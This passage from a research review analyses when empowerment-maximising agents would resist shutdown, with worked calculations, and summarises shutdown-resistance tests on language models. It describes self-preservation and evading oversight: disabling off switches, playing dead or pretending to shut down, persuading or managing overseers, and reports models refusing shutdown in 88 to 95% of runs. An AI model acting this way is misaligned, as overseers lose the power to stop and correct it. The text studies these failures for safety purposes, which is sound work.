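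This protection is weak, because a capable agent could infer what the switch does from a manual or from seeing people switch off other machines. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which discusses how regulation could ensure that people can stop AI agents, reports earlier research showing that repeated interruptions can teach a reinforcement learner either to avoid them or to seek them. Only some learning algorithms can be made safely interruptible.

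Whether an empowerment maximiser learns to resist interruption would depend on where it finds itself afterwards. If people always restart it in a room with many exits, it may come to prefer being interrupted. A curious agent can react differently, because familiarity lowers its reward but does not in itself lower empowerment. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites experiments in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in games even when death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar.

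Short horizons also offer some protection, though less than the first row of the table suggests. Even a controller that only compares the states one step ahead would disable the switch in the example, because disabling it gives an expected score of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 bits, compared with 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 bits for leaving it alone.

A low discount factor does more to discourage resistance if resisting immediately reduces the agent's empowerment. Suppose the agent must spend a step in a passage where all its actions have the same result before it can disable the switch. It will do this only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.69, so it disables the switch at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5.

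The switch reduces the agent's empowerment far more when the score has a longer horizon. If the agent measures its control five steps ahead instead of one, there is a 67% chance that somebody will have switched it off by then, and its empowerment with the working switch falls from 2.4 bits to just under 1.

### Whether the agent can do anything about it

An agent may have a reason to resist shutdown but no means of doing so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on scheming AI systems, separates an agent's *propensity* to avoid shutdown from its *capability* to do so. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents with fixed goals. Such an agent would benefit if people had less power to override it, but it has an incentive to reduce that power only if some available action would gain it more than it loses.

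A designer might therefore put the switch where the agent can't touch it, but the agent can still avoid shutdown by leaving the building, hiding from whoever would press it, or persuading them not to. The agent that Mohamed and Rezende trained to maximise empowerment fled from a predator without doing anything to the predator.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna describe a further possibility, "playing dead", in which the agent goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave later. They prove that if all near-optimal policies shut down promptly in one world, then sufficiently near-optimal policies that do not play dead will also shut down promptly in a sufficiently similar world. On average, they take at most about one step longer. Without the condition that policies do not play dead, an arbitrarily small change to the world can produce an agent that never shuts down.

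Their theorem offers little reassurance about an empowerment maximiser, because it applies only where shutting down is already the best policy. If people stopped watching such an agent once it appeared to be off, it would benefit from pretending to shut down, because it would keep its options and face less risk of a real shutdown.

### Whether other goals could outweigh control

A pure empowerment maximiser has no other goals by definition, but a useful machine would probably have some, and this weakens the argument considerably. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that would find control useful will not necessarily pursue it when doing so conflicts with its other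 values, so we need to know what those values are and how much they matter to it.

In the example, an agent with γ = 0.9 would disable the switch unless another consideration worth more than 15.4 bits weighed against doing so. With γ = 0.99, that consideration would have to be worth more than 228.5 bits. The gain from disabling the switch grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no fixed amount is enough for every horizon. *The Law of Stop* reports a related result by Benavoli and colleagues. A designer who wants to forbid disobeying a shutdown command in all cases cannot express this on an ordinary utility scale, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward, so the command has to take absolute priority instead.

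Conitzer discusses making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The agent would run inside two nested *sandboxes*, or restricted computing environments, with an easy-to-use shutdown button just outside the inner one. The inner sandbox would be weak enough that any worrying capability would let the agent escape. An agent that could escape would switch itself off, so it would do its work only if it could not get out.

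Conitzer raises several objections to the idea. The agent might change the world drastically to make sure it stayed off, or its owners might strengthen the inner sandbox every time it shut itself down. It might also gather power while still looking for a way out. Making empowerment the secondary goal would worsen this last problem, since the agent would then have two reasons to gather control.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes another approach, in which Cullen and colleagues train agents to compare only histories of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to avoid shutdown merely to run for longer. Thorstad objects that it will also pass up longer histories in which it could do much more good.

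This approach has an additional weakness when empowerment is the reward, because the risk of shutdown lowers a state's score even if nobody ever presses the switch. Suppose the agent runs for exactly five steps, without discounting. If the switch works throughout, the agent collects 5 × 2.4 = 12 bits. If it disables the switch in the first step, it collects 2.4 + 4 × 3 = 14.4 bits. The agent therefore still has a reason to disable the switch, even though doing so doesn't make the run longer.

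### Whether a request changes the agent's mind

A request to shut down might also change what an agent prefers. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk but prefers to drop it once told to. Similarly, a person's request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about disasters may then prefer to be off.

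Thorstad uses this point against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. According to the theorem, an agent that meets six conditions and prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to stop people from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about having interfered. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about having interfered after they asked it to stop.

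This reply works for many possible agents but not for a pure empowerment maximiser, which is indifferent to having disobeyed. It would treat a request as evidence that somebody is about to press the switch, much as it would treat rising lava as a reason to build a dam. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark similarly limits the argument to agents whose goal is settled and who see no value in being corrected. Agents that are uncertain about their goals may, under certain conditions, do better to defer to people, but an empowerment maximiser is certain of its goal.

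### Interference short of shutdown

People can also interfere with an agent without switching it off. We can treat this as noise in the channel from the agent's actions to their outcomes. Suppose a person replaces the agent's action with a random one a quarter of the time, and the agent can't tell when this happens. The agent then ends up in the room it chose with probability 0.75 + 0.25/8 = 0.78, and its empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 1.6.

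The loss depends on how the person interferes as well as how often:

| What the person does | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 |
| Permanently locks one of the eight rooms | 2.81 |
| Replaces a quarter of actions with random ones, and the outcome shows when | 2.25 |
| Replaces a quarter of actions with "stay", without any other sign | 2.11 |
| Replaces a quarter of actions with random ones, without any sign | 1.63 |

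A fixed rule reduces the agent's empowerment only a little because the actions it still allows have reliable effects. Hidden, random corrections reduce it most because they make it hard to infer the agent's action from the outcome. An empowerment maximiser would therefore have less reason to resist open, predictable supervision than surprise interventions, although predictable supervision is also easier to evade.

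Supervision may not even reduce the agent's empowerment. Suppose the person switches the agent off only if it enters the eighth room. The agent's possible outcomes are now the other seven rooms and "off", which is still eight outcomes, so its empowerment is still 3 bits. The agent can stay out of the eighth room, and it would gain no empowerment by disabling the switch, though it would still gain some by controlling it.

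This result is fragile. If the person also presses the switch by mistake in one step out of twenty, empowerment falls to 2.74 bits. With γ = 0.9, leaving the switch alone is then worth 18.9, compared with 28.4 for disabling it. A small rate of arbitrary shutdowns affects this agent far more than a strict rule that people apply consistently.

### People as part of the agent's control

A person can also add to an agent's empowerment. Suppose the person will fetch any one of four tools at the agent's request while the agent moves to a room. There are now 8 × 4 = 32 possible outcomes, so the agent has 5 bits. If the same person also presses the switch with probability 0.2 at each step, and an agent that is off perceives neither the room nor the tool, it has 0.8 × 5 = 4 bits. With γ = 0.9, its choices compare as follows:

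| Choice | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Leave the person and the switch alone | 14.3 |
| Drive the person away, losing the help as well as the threat | 25.6 |
| Disable the switch and keep the person's help | 40.0 |

The agent does best to disable the switch and keep the person around, because it benefits from the person's help but not from their having the switch. If its only options were to leave both alone or drive the person away, it would leave both alone only if the chance of shutdown was below about 6% per step.

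The agent could gain still more control through persuasion. If it could talk the person into either pressing the switch or leaving it alone, it would in effect decide whether the switch was pressed.

Clark reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Clark argues that an agent whose goal includes human welfare would not destroy people, but could still manage their decisions so that they never override it. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, harm to the few people who can shut the agent down counts for little. Five overseers in a population of five million make up one-millionth of the total. The result depends on this way of adding up welfare and on the agent having a settled goal, and Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are.

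### From resisting shutdown to harming people

Disabling an off switch takes away a person's choice about whether the machine runs. Whether it leads to anything worse depends on what the machine does next. In two papers from June 2026, Thorstad argues that researchers have not justified the claim that shutdown avoidance would lead to catastrophe.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes an agent that sometimes resists shutdown from one that resists when its actions would cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the usual evidence supports only the first description. A catastrophe would set back many goals badly, so a general tendency towards self-preservation does not show what an agent would do in one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar point about the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The theorems concern keeping options open, which an agent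 could do in order to save whales, whereas the feared outcome is the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

Thorstad also objects to counting shuffled reward functions, and to assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn every goal that fits its training data. These objections have less force for an empowerment maximiser, because its designer has specified the reward. A trained system might still learn to pursue something other than that reward.

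An agent that resists shutdown or interference will not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The definition of empowerment does not require people to lose control when the agent gains it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's empowerment rises along with its own. Driving people away can also reduce an agent's options, as the example with the four tools shows.

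However, nothing in the definition protects people. If an agent reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, as in the blocks experiment by Salge and colleagues, it can harm people who depend on those surroundings without ever opposing them directly. People could normally stop this harm by switching the agent off, so resistance to shutdown makes other harms worse. How serious they become depends on how capable the agent is and how much its interests conflict with people's, and the calculations here don't determine either.

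Thorstad uses Dreamland, the closed network of harmless states, to pose a dilemma for arguments that count options, which makes it an especially interesting case for empowerment. If agents prefer more options, people could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is no better than being off, we can't learn much about shutdown by counting options.

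An empowerment maximiser falls under the first possibility. If Dreamland has 1,024 states and the agent can get from any of them to any other in one step, its empowerment there is 10 bits. Outside Dreamland, its empowerment is at most 3 bits, even if it disables its off switch. Empowerment does not depend on whether the states matter, so the agent would enter Dreamland. This solution works only if the designer counts Dreamland's states as outcomes and the agent does not expect people to turn off the computer that runs Dreamland. If the agent did expect that, it would have a reason to secure the computer before entering.

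### Evidence from agents in games

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an empowerment maximiser has an off switch that a person controls. The closest evidence comes from how agents respond to dangers in games. In Crafter, the agent that Ji and colleagues trained to control its inventory learned to dodge and kill enemies. Earlier agents escaped from lava and predators. These results support the premise that an agent loses its empowerment when it can no longer act, and show that some agents can learn to prevent this.

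The zombie and lava examples are weaker evidence about a person with a switch. A zombie attacks often, so the agent gets plenty of practice, whereas a person might press a switch once or never. A person can also help the agent, make requests and respond to good behaviour, which lava can't do. The calculations show that all of these differences can affect the agent's best policy.

In a simple experiment on a small grid, a simulated person could press a switch at random, and the agent could disable the switch, take it or leave it alone. In a control condition, the switch would do nothing. An agent that planned with an accurate model should interfere with the switch only if it worked. A learning agent would be a better test, because it would have to discover what the switch did before it had any reason to avoid it. Varying the discount factor and the person's predictability would test the other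 predictions.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Many more shutdown experiments have been run on language models, but developers did not train these models to maximise empowerment. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and observed how seven models responded, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran 63,000 tests and let the models check whether each request came from an authorised operator. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' conversations. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

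Some of the apparent resistance was probably caution. When the models had no way to verify requests, Qwen's resistance rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. But a model that obeys every request is easy for an attacker to stop. When the researchers hid shutdown requests in files and other data that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

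The reasons the models gave concerned their tasks more than control. In the programming tests, 14% of non-compliant responses said the work was nearly finished and 12% put the task first, while just over half gave no reason. Non-compliance also rose from 0.3% early in these recordings to 1.2% near the end. An agent acting only to keep its options open would have no reason to comply less as it neared the end of a task, but on the command-line tasks non-compliance was lowest near the end. A model's explanation also may not reflect why it acted, and Biyani and colleagues do not treat the stated reasons as evidence of underlying motives.

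Instructions can make a large difference too. In a test Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models partway through a series of maths problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

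Summerfield and colleagues compare research of this kind with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied on anecdotes and lacked proper controls. They ask for clearer theories and control conditions before anyone attributes motives to a model. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tested a small model's choices between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios, and similarly cautions that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

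Tests like these can show whether a particular model stops when asked, and which wording or tools make it more likely to stop. To learn what an agent rewarded for control would do, researchers would have to train one and give it an off switch.

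## Rewarding or penalising an agent's own empowerment for safety

An empowerment maximiser has a reason to disable its off switch, yet several researchers have rewarded empowerment to make robots safer. Their concern was accidents such as collisions, which a robot can avoid if it still has room to brake or turn. Others have proposed penalising empowerment for safety, because a robot with more control, such as a key to every room, can do more damage if something goes wrong.

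### The longer, safer tunnel

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, call a state intrinsically safe if the agent can reach many different futures from it, because the agent can then act to prevent the bad ones. They tested the idea with a ball in the two-tunnel box described earlier, where the middle tunnel is narrower but closer to the goal.

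The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus β times its five-step empowerment at every step. Empowerment is lower in the narrow tunnel because the ball bumps into the walls more often, and a blocked move has less effect. Agents trained with a higher β preferred the wider tunnel more strongly, although it took longer.

The experiment shows that an empowerment bonus can change an agent's route, but not that it prevents accidents. Nothing in the box could harm the ball, and when the ball hit a wall, the simulation moved it back to the wall's surface. The narrow tunnel was "dangerous" only in the sense that the agent had less control there.

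A β that is too large can also keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the discount factor is 0.95, so an agent next to the goal loses 0.05 by waiting a step. If the bonus for that step is worth more than 0.05, the agent does better to wait, and it faces the same choice at the next step. With an empowerment of 3 bits, the agent keeps waiting for any β above about 0.017.

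### Room for a drone to manoeuvre

C-STEP, the navigation method that scores a state by the volume a robot can reach without a collision, avoids this problem by multiplying the two parts of the reward instead of adding them. Daubt and Redder use

reward = e^(−distance to target) × log(c × reachable volume)

A robot five metres from its target earns less than a hundredth of what it would earn at the target with the same room around it, so it gains little by lingering in an open space. The designer sets the safety coefficient c. The reward is positive only if the reachable volume is greater than 1/c, so a lower c demands more room. (Daubt and Redder give the threshold as c, but 1/c follows from their formula and fits their remark that a lower c is safer.)

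The reachable volume depends on speed as well as position. A drone hovering a metre from a wall can go almost anywhere in the next second, but one flying at the wall may be unable to avoid it. A penalty for being near walls would treat the two alike. The horizon has to suit the machine, because every simulated path may end in a collision if the horizon is long, and hardly any will if it is very short. Daubt and Redder suggest using the time the robot needs to stop from full speed, and they used one second for the drone.

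In a maze with a short, narrow path and a long, wide one, an agent with the ordinary navigation reward took the narrow path and collided more often. The agent with the C-STEP reward took the wide path. Daubt and Redder then tested simulated drones on 100 maps with passages of varying width:

| Reward | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | 82% | 6.56 s |
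| C-STEP, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| C-STEP, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| C-STEP, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The most cautious drone failed once instead of 18 times and spent 86% less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle, but it took 16% longer.

This is better evidence than the tunnel experiment, because the drones could crash. But the comparison drone received no explicit penalty for crashing. It only lost its later rewards, because a collision ended the episode. A simple collision penalty might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement. Daubt and Redder did not compare C-STEP with other safety methods, run statistical tests or fly a real drone, and they list all three as future work. C-STEP also doesn't guarantee safety, because it only makes crowded places less rewarding. A *control barrier function*, an established alternative, keeps a robot inside a set of states that engineers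 have defined as safe.

### Low empowerment as a warning

Rifel (2025) proposes a more direct use in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. A *runtime safety filter* would check the robot's empowerment while it works and steer it away from states where empowerment is low, from which it is unlikely to recover. Rifel plans to start with a pendulum, then move on to a robot arm that picks up and places objects in a workspace with no-go zones. Rifel would set a high penalty for low empowerment early in training, when a robot makes most of its mistakes, and reduce it once the robot has basic skills. Rifel predicts fewer safety violations but slower learning, and has not yet reported results.

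The no-go zones will be hard to detect from empowerment. A zone that is forbidden because people work there may be a wide open space where the arm can move freely, so its high empowerment would not mark it as dangerous. Low empowerment would wrongly mark shutdown as dangerous, along with a narrow slot where the arm is supposed to place an object. A filter that blocked every move towards low empowerment would block the off switch unless its designer made an exception.

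### Penalising influence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests subtracting a robot's empowerment from its reward to limit damage to its surroundings. Its example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never means to use the water there, Amodei and colleagues would prefer that it not put itself in a position to cause so much damage so easily. Under their proposal, a robot locked in a small room would receive a small penalty. If it had the key, the penalty would be larger, because it could soon affect the world outside.

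They immediately add that the idea would not quite work as stated, and give three counterexamples.

Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can choose an outcome, regardless of how large the outcome's effects are. Suppose a robot can press a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses. Choosing whether to press it adds at most 1 bit to the robot's empowerment, the same as a switch for a desk lamp. Being able to put a mug in any of eight places on a desk is worth 3 bits, so a penalty proportional to empowerment would be at least three times as large for controlling the mug as for controlling the power supply.

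If a bystander writes down everything a robot does, and the notebook counts as part of the outcome, each sequence of actions leads to a different outcome. A robot that can choose among five actions at each step then has about 23 bits of empowerment over ten steps, the maximum possible, even if its actions affect nothing but the notebook. A penalty on empowerment would give the robot a reason to avoid observers and stop people from keeping logs, even though observers and logs make it easier to supervise.

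A robot that can break a vase or leave it alone has 1 bit of control over it, and none once the vase is broken. If we penalise empowerment with γ = 0.9, the penalty adds up to 10 bits over time if the robot leaves the vase intact, but only 1 bit if it smashes the vase straight away. Locking the vase in a cupboard that the robot cannot open would also reduce the penalty, but the robot has no reason to prefer this to smashing the vase. If we reward empowerment instead, these totals become rewards, so the robot keeps the vase intact.

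Amodei and colleagues still thought the approach was worth pursuing, because it shows that a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence. They left finding a more accurate measure of influence to later work.

### Taking the sushi off the belt

Rewarding empowerment may save the vase, but it can also lead an agent to interfere with people. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it when it reaches the end of the belt. Once the sushi is eaten, the agent can no longer choose whether to move it, so an agent rewarded for keeping its options open has a reason to take the sushi away.

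Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. They tested penalties on lost options in the restaurant, but not an empowerment maximiser. When the penalty was based on comparing the agent's options with those it had at the start, the agent took the sushi off the belt, even though it could reach its goal just as quickly without doing so. When the comparison was with the options it would have had if it had done nothing, the agent left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it in that case too.

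Applying the same comparison to empowerment, by penalising any fall below the level that doing nothing would have produced, would not always protect the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues object that the agent could replace the sushi with a vase. If it can move either object to any of four places, its empowerment is 2 bits before and after the swap, so it receives no penalty for destroying the sushi.

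Their own measure, *relative reachability*, checks each state separately:

penalty = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). In a world of eight states, four with sushi and four with a vase, the swap makes four states unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. The four newly reachable states do not reduce the penalty.

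### Five steps or six

A penalty also needs a scale that does not change arbitrarily. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, a hub with four rooms, the robot would receive an empowerment penalty of 2 bits with a horizon of five steps and zero with a horizon of six.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) raise a related objection in *Conservative Agency*, that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions, but they do not elaborate. The size of an action can be a problem, though duplicate actions cannot, because channel capacity ignores them. For example, a robot that moves one metre per action cannot reach a light switch three metres away within two steps. If it moves two metres per action, it can reach the switch, which adds to its empowerment.

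Schneider and colleagues used a weighted sum of empowerment over many horizons, which greatly reduces the first problem. If the weights fall by a tenth with each extra step and add up to 1, the hub scores 1.05 bits and each room 0.95. The designer no longer has to choose a single horizon but must still choose how quickly the weights fall.

### Penalising changes in both directions

*Conservative Agency* replaces empowerment with the agent's ability to earn a set of randomly chosen rewards. This method, *attainable utility preservation*, compares each action with doing nothing and penalises any increase or decrease in that ability. Breaking a vase changes how well the agent could do at any goal that involves the vase, so breaking it no longer reduces the penalty.

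Penalising increases in ability discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown, even though we would not normally mind a machine becoming better at useful things. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to earn any reward. Hiding in the factory would preserve its abilities, which counts as an increase compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would not apply.

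Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small world where an agent could disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. When the comparison was with a case where the agent had never acted, agents penalised only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalised for changes in either direction left it working. Krakovna and colleagues note that the second kind of penalty also discourages improvements that people would want.

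A penalty on both gains and losses of ability can still fail if the comparison covers too few steps. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it waits for one step, it can still disable the switch in the next, so waiting hardly seems to reduce its abilities. In an example from *Conservative Agency*, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor used in the experiments. The version of the method that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test for this reason. Simulating several steps of inaction after each choice before comparing the results fixes this problem.

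Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later applied the method to larger, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to simple rules. With only one randomly chosen reward to preserve, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead.

No published experiment appears to have penalised only increases in empowerment itself. Such a penalty would discourage the agent in the eight-room building from disabling its switch. It would also remove the incentive to break the vase, because the agent would earn nothing for reducing its empowerment. But it would not protect the vase from a robot that could save time by breaking it, and the button for the million houses would still count as only 1 bit of empowerment.

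### Limiting actions, or power over people

A cap can limit what an agent does instead of what it could do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that optimises a fixed, imperfect description of what people want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the description contains an impractically large amount of information. Random behaviour is safe under these conditions because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

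They then penalise the agent for departing from an *uninformed policy*, such as one produced by an untrained neural network. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The theorem shows that, however little information the description contains, some description of that size and some penalty strength let the agent do better than the uninformed policy. It assumes that some of the best uninformed policies do better than others in the real world, and it doesn't show how to find this useful middle setting.

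These theorems do not directly cover an empowerment reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that the reward gains no information from the environment, but an empowerment reward depends on how the environment works. Their cap on divergence also limits something different from empowerment. It restricts how much more likely a robot is to press the button for the million houses than an untrained robot would be, whereas a robot beside that button has the same empowerment whether or not it presses the button.

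*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines one agent's power over another as how much worse off the second would be if the first spent one step harming it as much as possible instead of following its usual policy. The first agent's power is zero if all its actions would leave the second equally well off.

This measure handles two of the three counterexamples. The button gives the robot power over everyone in a million houses, while the notebook gives it none if the notes make nobody worse off. The vase is still a problem because breaking it removes the robot's power to break it later, so a penalty on power alone would favour breaking it now. Only the owner's loss would count against doing so. The measure also requires knowing what matters to other people, which empowerment was designed to avoid.

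### The robot's body and the shared world

The proposals to reward empowerment and the proposals to penalise it mostly concern different outcomes. C-STEP counts the positions a drone could be in one second from now, while Amodei and colleagues were worried about what an agent could do to electronics, power supplies and other people's belongings. A drone in an empty hall has a great deal of control over its own movement and very little over anything else, whereas a machine bolted to the floor beside a button that cuts a city's power can hardly move but can black out the city.

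A designer could therefore reward the robot for control of its own body and path, over a horizon of about the time it needs to stop, and separately penalise changes to the things it shares with people. Both parts are necessary because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, intrinsic motivation can help an agent avoid getting trapped or damaged but does not discourage it from damaging its environment.

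Once a robot can move things, control over its own movement is hard to separate from control over its surroundings. Salge and colleagues scored their flying agent only on where it could go, yet it cleared away most of the earth. C-STEP's drones could not move the walls. A robot that could move them might gain room to manoeuvre by going around an obstacle or by knocking it down, and a reward for control over its own path would not distinguish between the two.

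## Maximising people's empowerment instead of the agent's

An agent can gain control while the people around it lose some. For example, a robot that knocks down a wall to gain room for itself may take away somebody's shelter. A reward or penalty on the agent's own empowerment does not measure this loss, so several researchers have instead rewarded agents for increasing people's empowerment.

### Agents that share a world

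When several agents share a world, each one disturbs the outcomes that the others are trying to control. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat these disturbances as noise in each agent's channel.

For example, suppose two agents push the same cart, and the outcome for both is where the cart ends up. Both have a gain of 1, and the noise variance is 1. Alone, an agent with a power of 15 would have 2 bits of empowerment, and one with a power of 4 would have 1.16. When both push at once, the stronger agent has 1 bit and the weaker has 0.16. Each loses 1 bit, which is half of the stronger agent's empowerment and about 86% of the weaker agent's.

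If the agents can push in several directions, each agent's best way to divide its power among them depends on what the others do. Shah and colleagues repeat the water-filling calculation for each agent in turn until they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent could gain by changing only its own division. An *egoistic* agent then acts to raise its own empowerment, and an *altruistic* one acts to raise another agent's.

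Their first test uses two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent turns its own pendulum and tries to control its own angle. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung upright and stayed there, and the tendon held the weaker one back. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand one got upright even when its motor was too weak to do so alone.

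The second test is a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to align with their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, the flock settled on one direction and average empowerment fell. Egoistic agents kept more control over their headings by splitting into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, Shah and colleagues then made every agent but one altruistic towards a single leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the direction of the rest, who aligned with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

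The stronger pendulum held the weaker one back because that position gave it more control over itself, not because it was rewarded for doing so. The experiment shows that an agent maximising its own empowerment can reduce other agents' empowerment, and that altruism towards one agent can reduce everyone else's. It doesn't show that learning machines would dominate people, because the agents had exact models of their worlds and chose each action as if the others would do nothing.

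### Rewarding an assistant for a person's control

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes human empowerment as part of a general guide for robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, but a robot would need to understand words such as "harm" to follow these laws. Salge and Polani replace the laws with three measures of empowerment, for the robot's self-preservation, the protection of its human partner and its response to the partner's actions. An injured or trapped person can do less, so a robot that keeps the person's empowerment high has a reason to prevent injury and a reason not to lock the person in a padded room.

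Salge and Polani illustrated these ideas with small proof-of-principle scenarios. Their proposal still rewards the robot's own empowerment, so the robot keeps some reason to resist being switched off. How much this matters depends on how heavily a designer weights each part of the reward.

In 2020, Du and colleagues used human empowerment as a training signal in *Assistance via Empowerment* (AvE). An AvE assistant earns a bonus for putting a person in a position to reach many different states, so it doesn't have to infer which one the person wants. Most assistants do try to infer this first, and they can do harm if they guess wrong. Channel capacity takes too long to calculate while a person waits, so the program simulates random actions from the current state and measures how widely the final states are spread. Du and colleagues also tested the method with real users, who controlled a simulated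 vehicle with the assistant's help.

Like other tests with random actions, this one can miss much of what a person could do on purpose.

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a similar substitute, which rewards an assistant for the number of states another agent can reach. In a grid world, the assistant opened a door for the other agent. With a long enough horizon, it also moved aside so that the other agent could enter a tunnel with a large reward at the end. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel and kept the other agent from the reward, because an agent inside a tunnel has few options.

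### Learning how much a person's actions matter

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works in larger environments. It measures the person's effective empowerment between a single action and the state a random number of steps later, as Song and colleagues do for language models. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over the states the two visit.

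For example, a person at a crossroads picks one of four corridors at random. If boxes block two of them, the person stays put half the time, and the outcome carries 1.5 bits of information about their choice. If the assistant clears the boxes, the outcome carries 2 bits. The assistant can make this half-bit increase without knowing where the person wants to go.

The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), compares two scores for a possible future, as EELMA does. Each score comes from a neural network. Both networks receive the assistant's action as input, but only one also receives the person's. The difference between the scores becomes the assistant's reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

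Myers and colleagues first tested ESR in a grid world from the AvE paper, where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up performing about equally well, though ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The "person" was a program trained to imitate human players, and the assistant received images of the kitchen. The table shows the average reward from the game.

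| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen, but the two older methods were weak baselines, since a random assistant did about as well or better. ESR did 21% to 40% better than the random assistant. It has not been shown to help real people, who may behave differently from the simulated ones.

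Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a long enough horizon, a person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. The constant depends on how reliably the person picks good actions. They assume that the person can reach every state and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Ji and colleagues' lower bound on an agent's return has a similar limitation.

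### When the assistant would accept the switch

An agent that maximises its own empowerment gains by disabling its off switch. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment has a reason not to disable the switch, because doing so would take an option away from that person.

Suppose an assistant can do any one of four tasks at a person's request. If the person can also press the off switch, they have five possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits of potential empowerment. If the assistant disables the switch, they have 2 bits. Without the assistant, they can do only two things, which gives them 1 bit. In one version, the assistant stays off for good once the person presses the switch. In another, the person can restart it, which is a third option while it is off, and does so half the time at each step. With γ = 0.9, the person's discounted total is:

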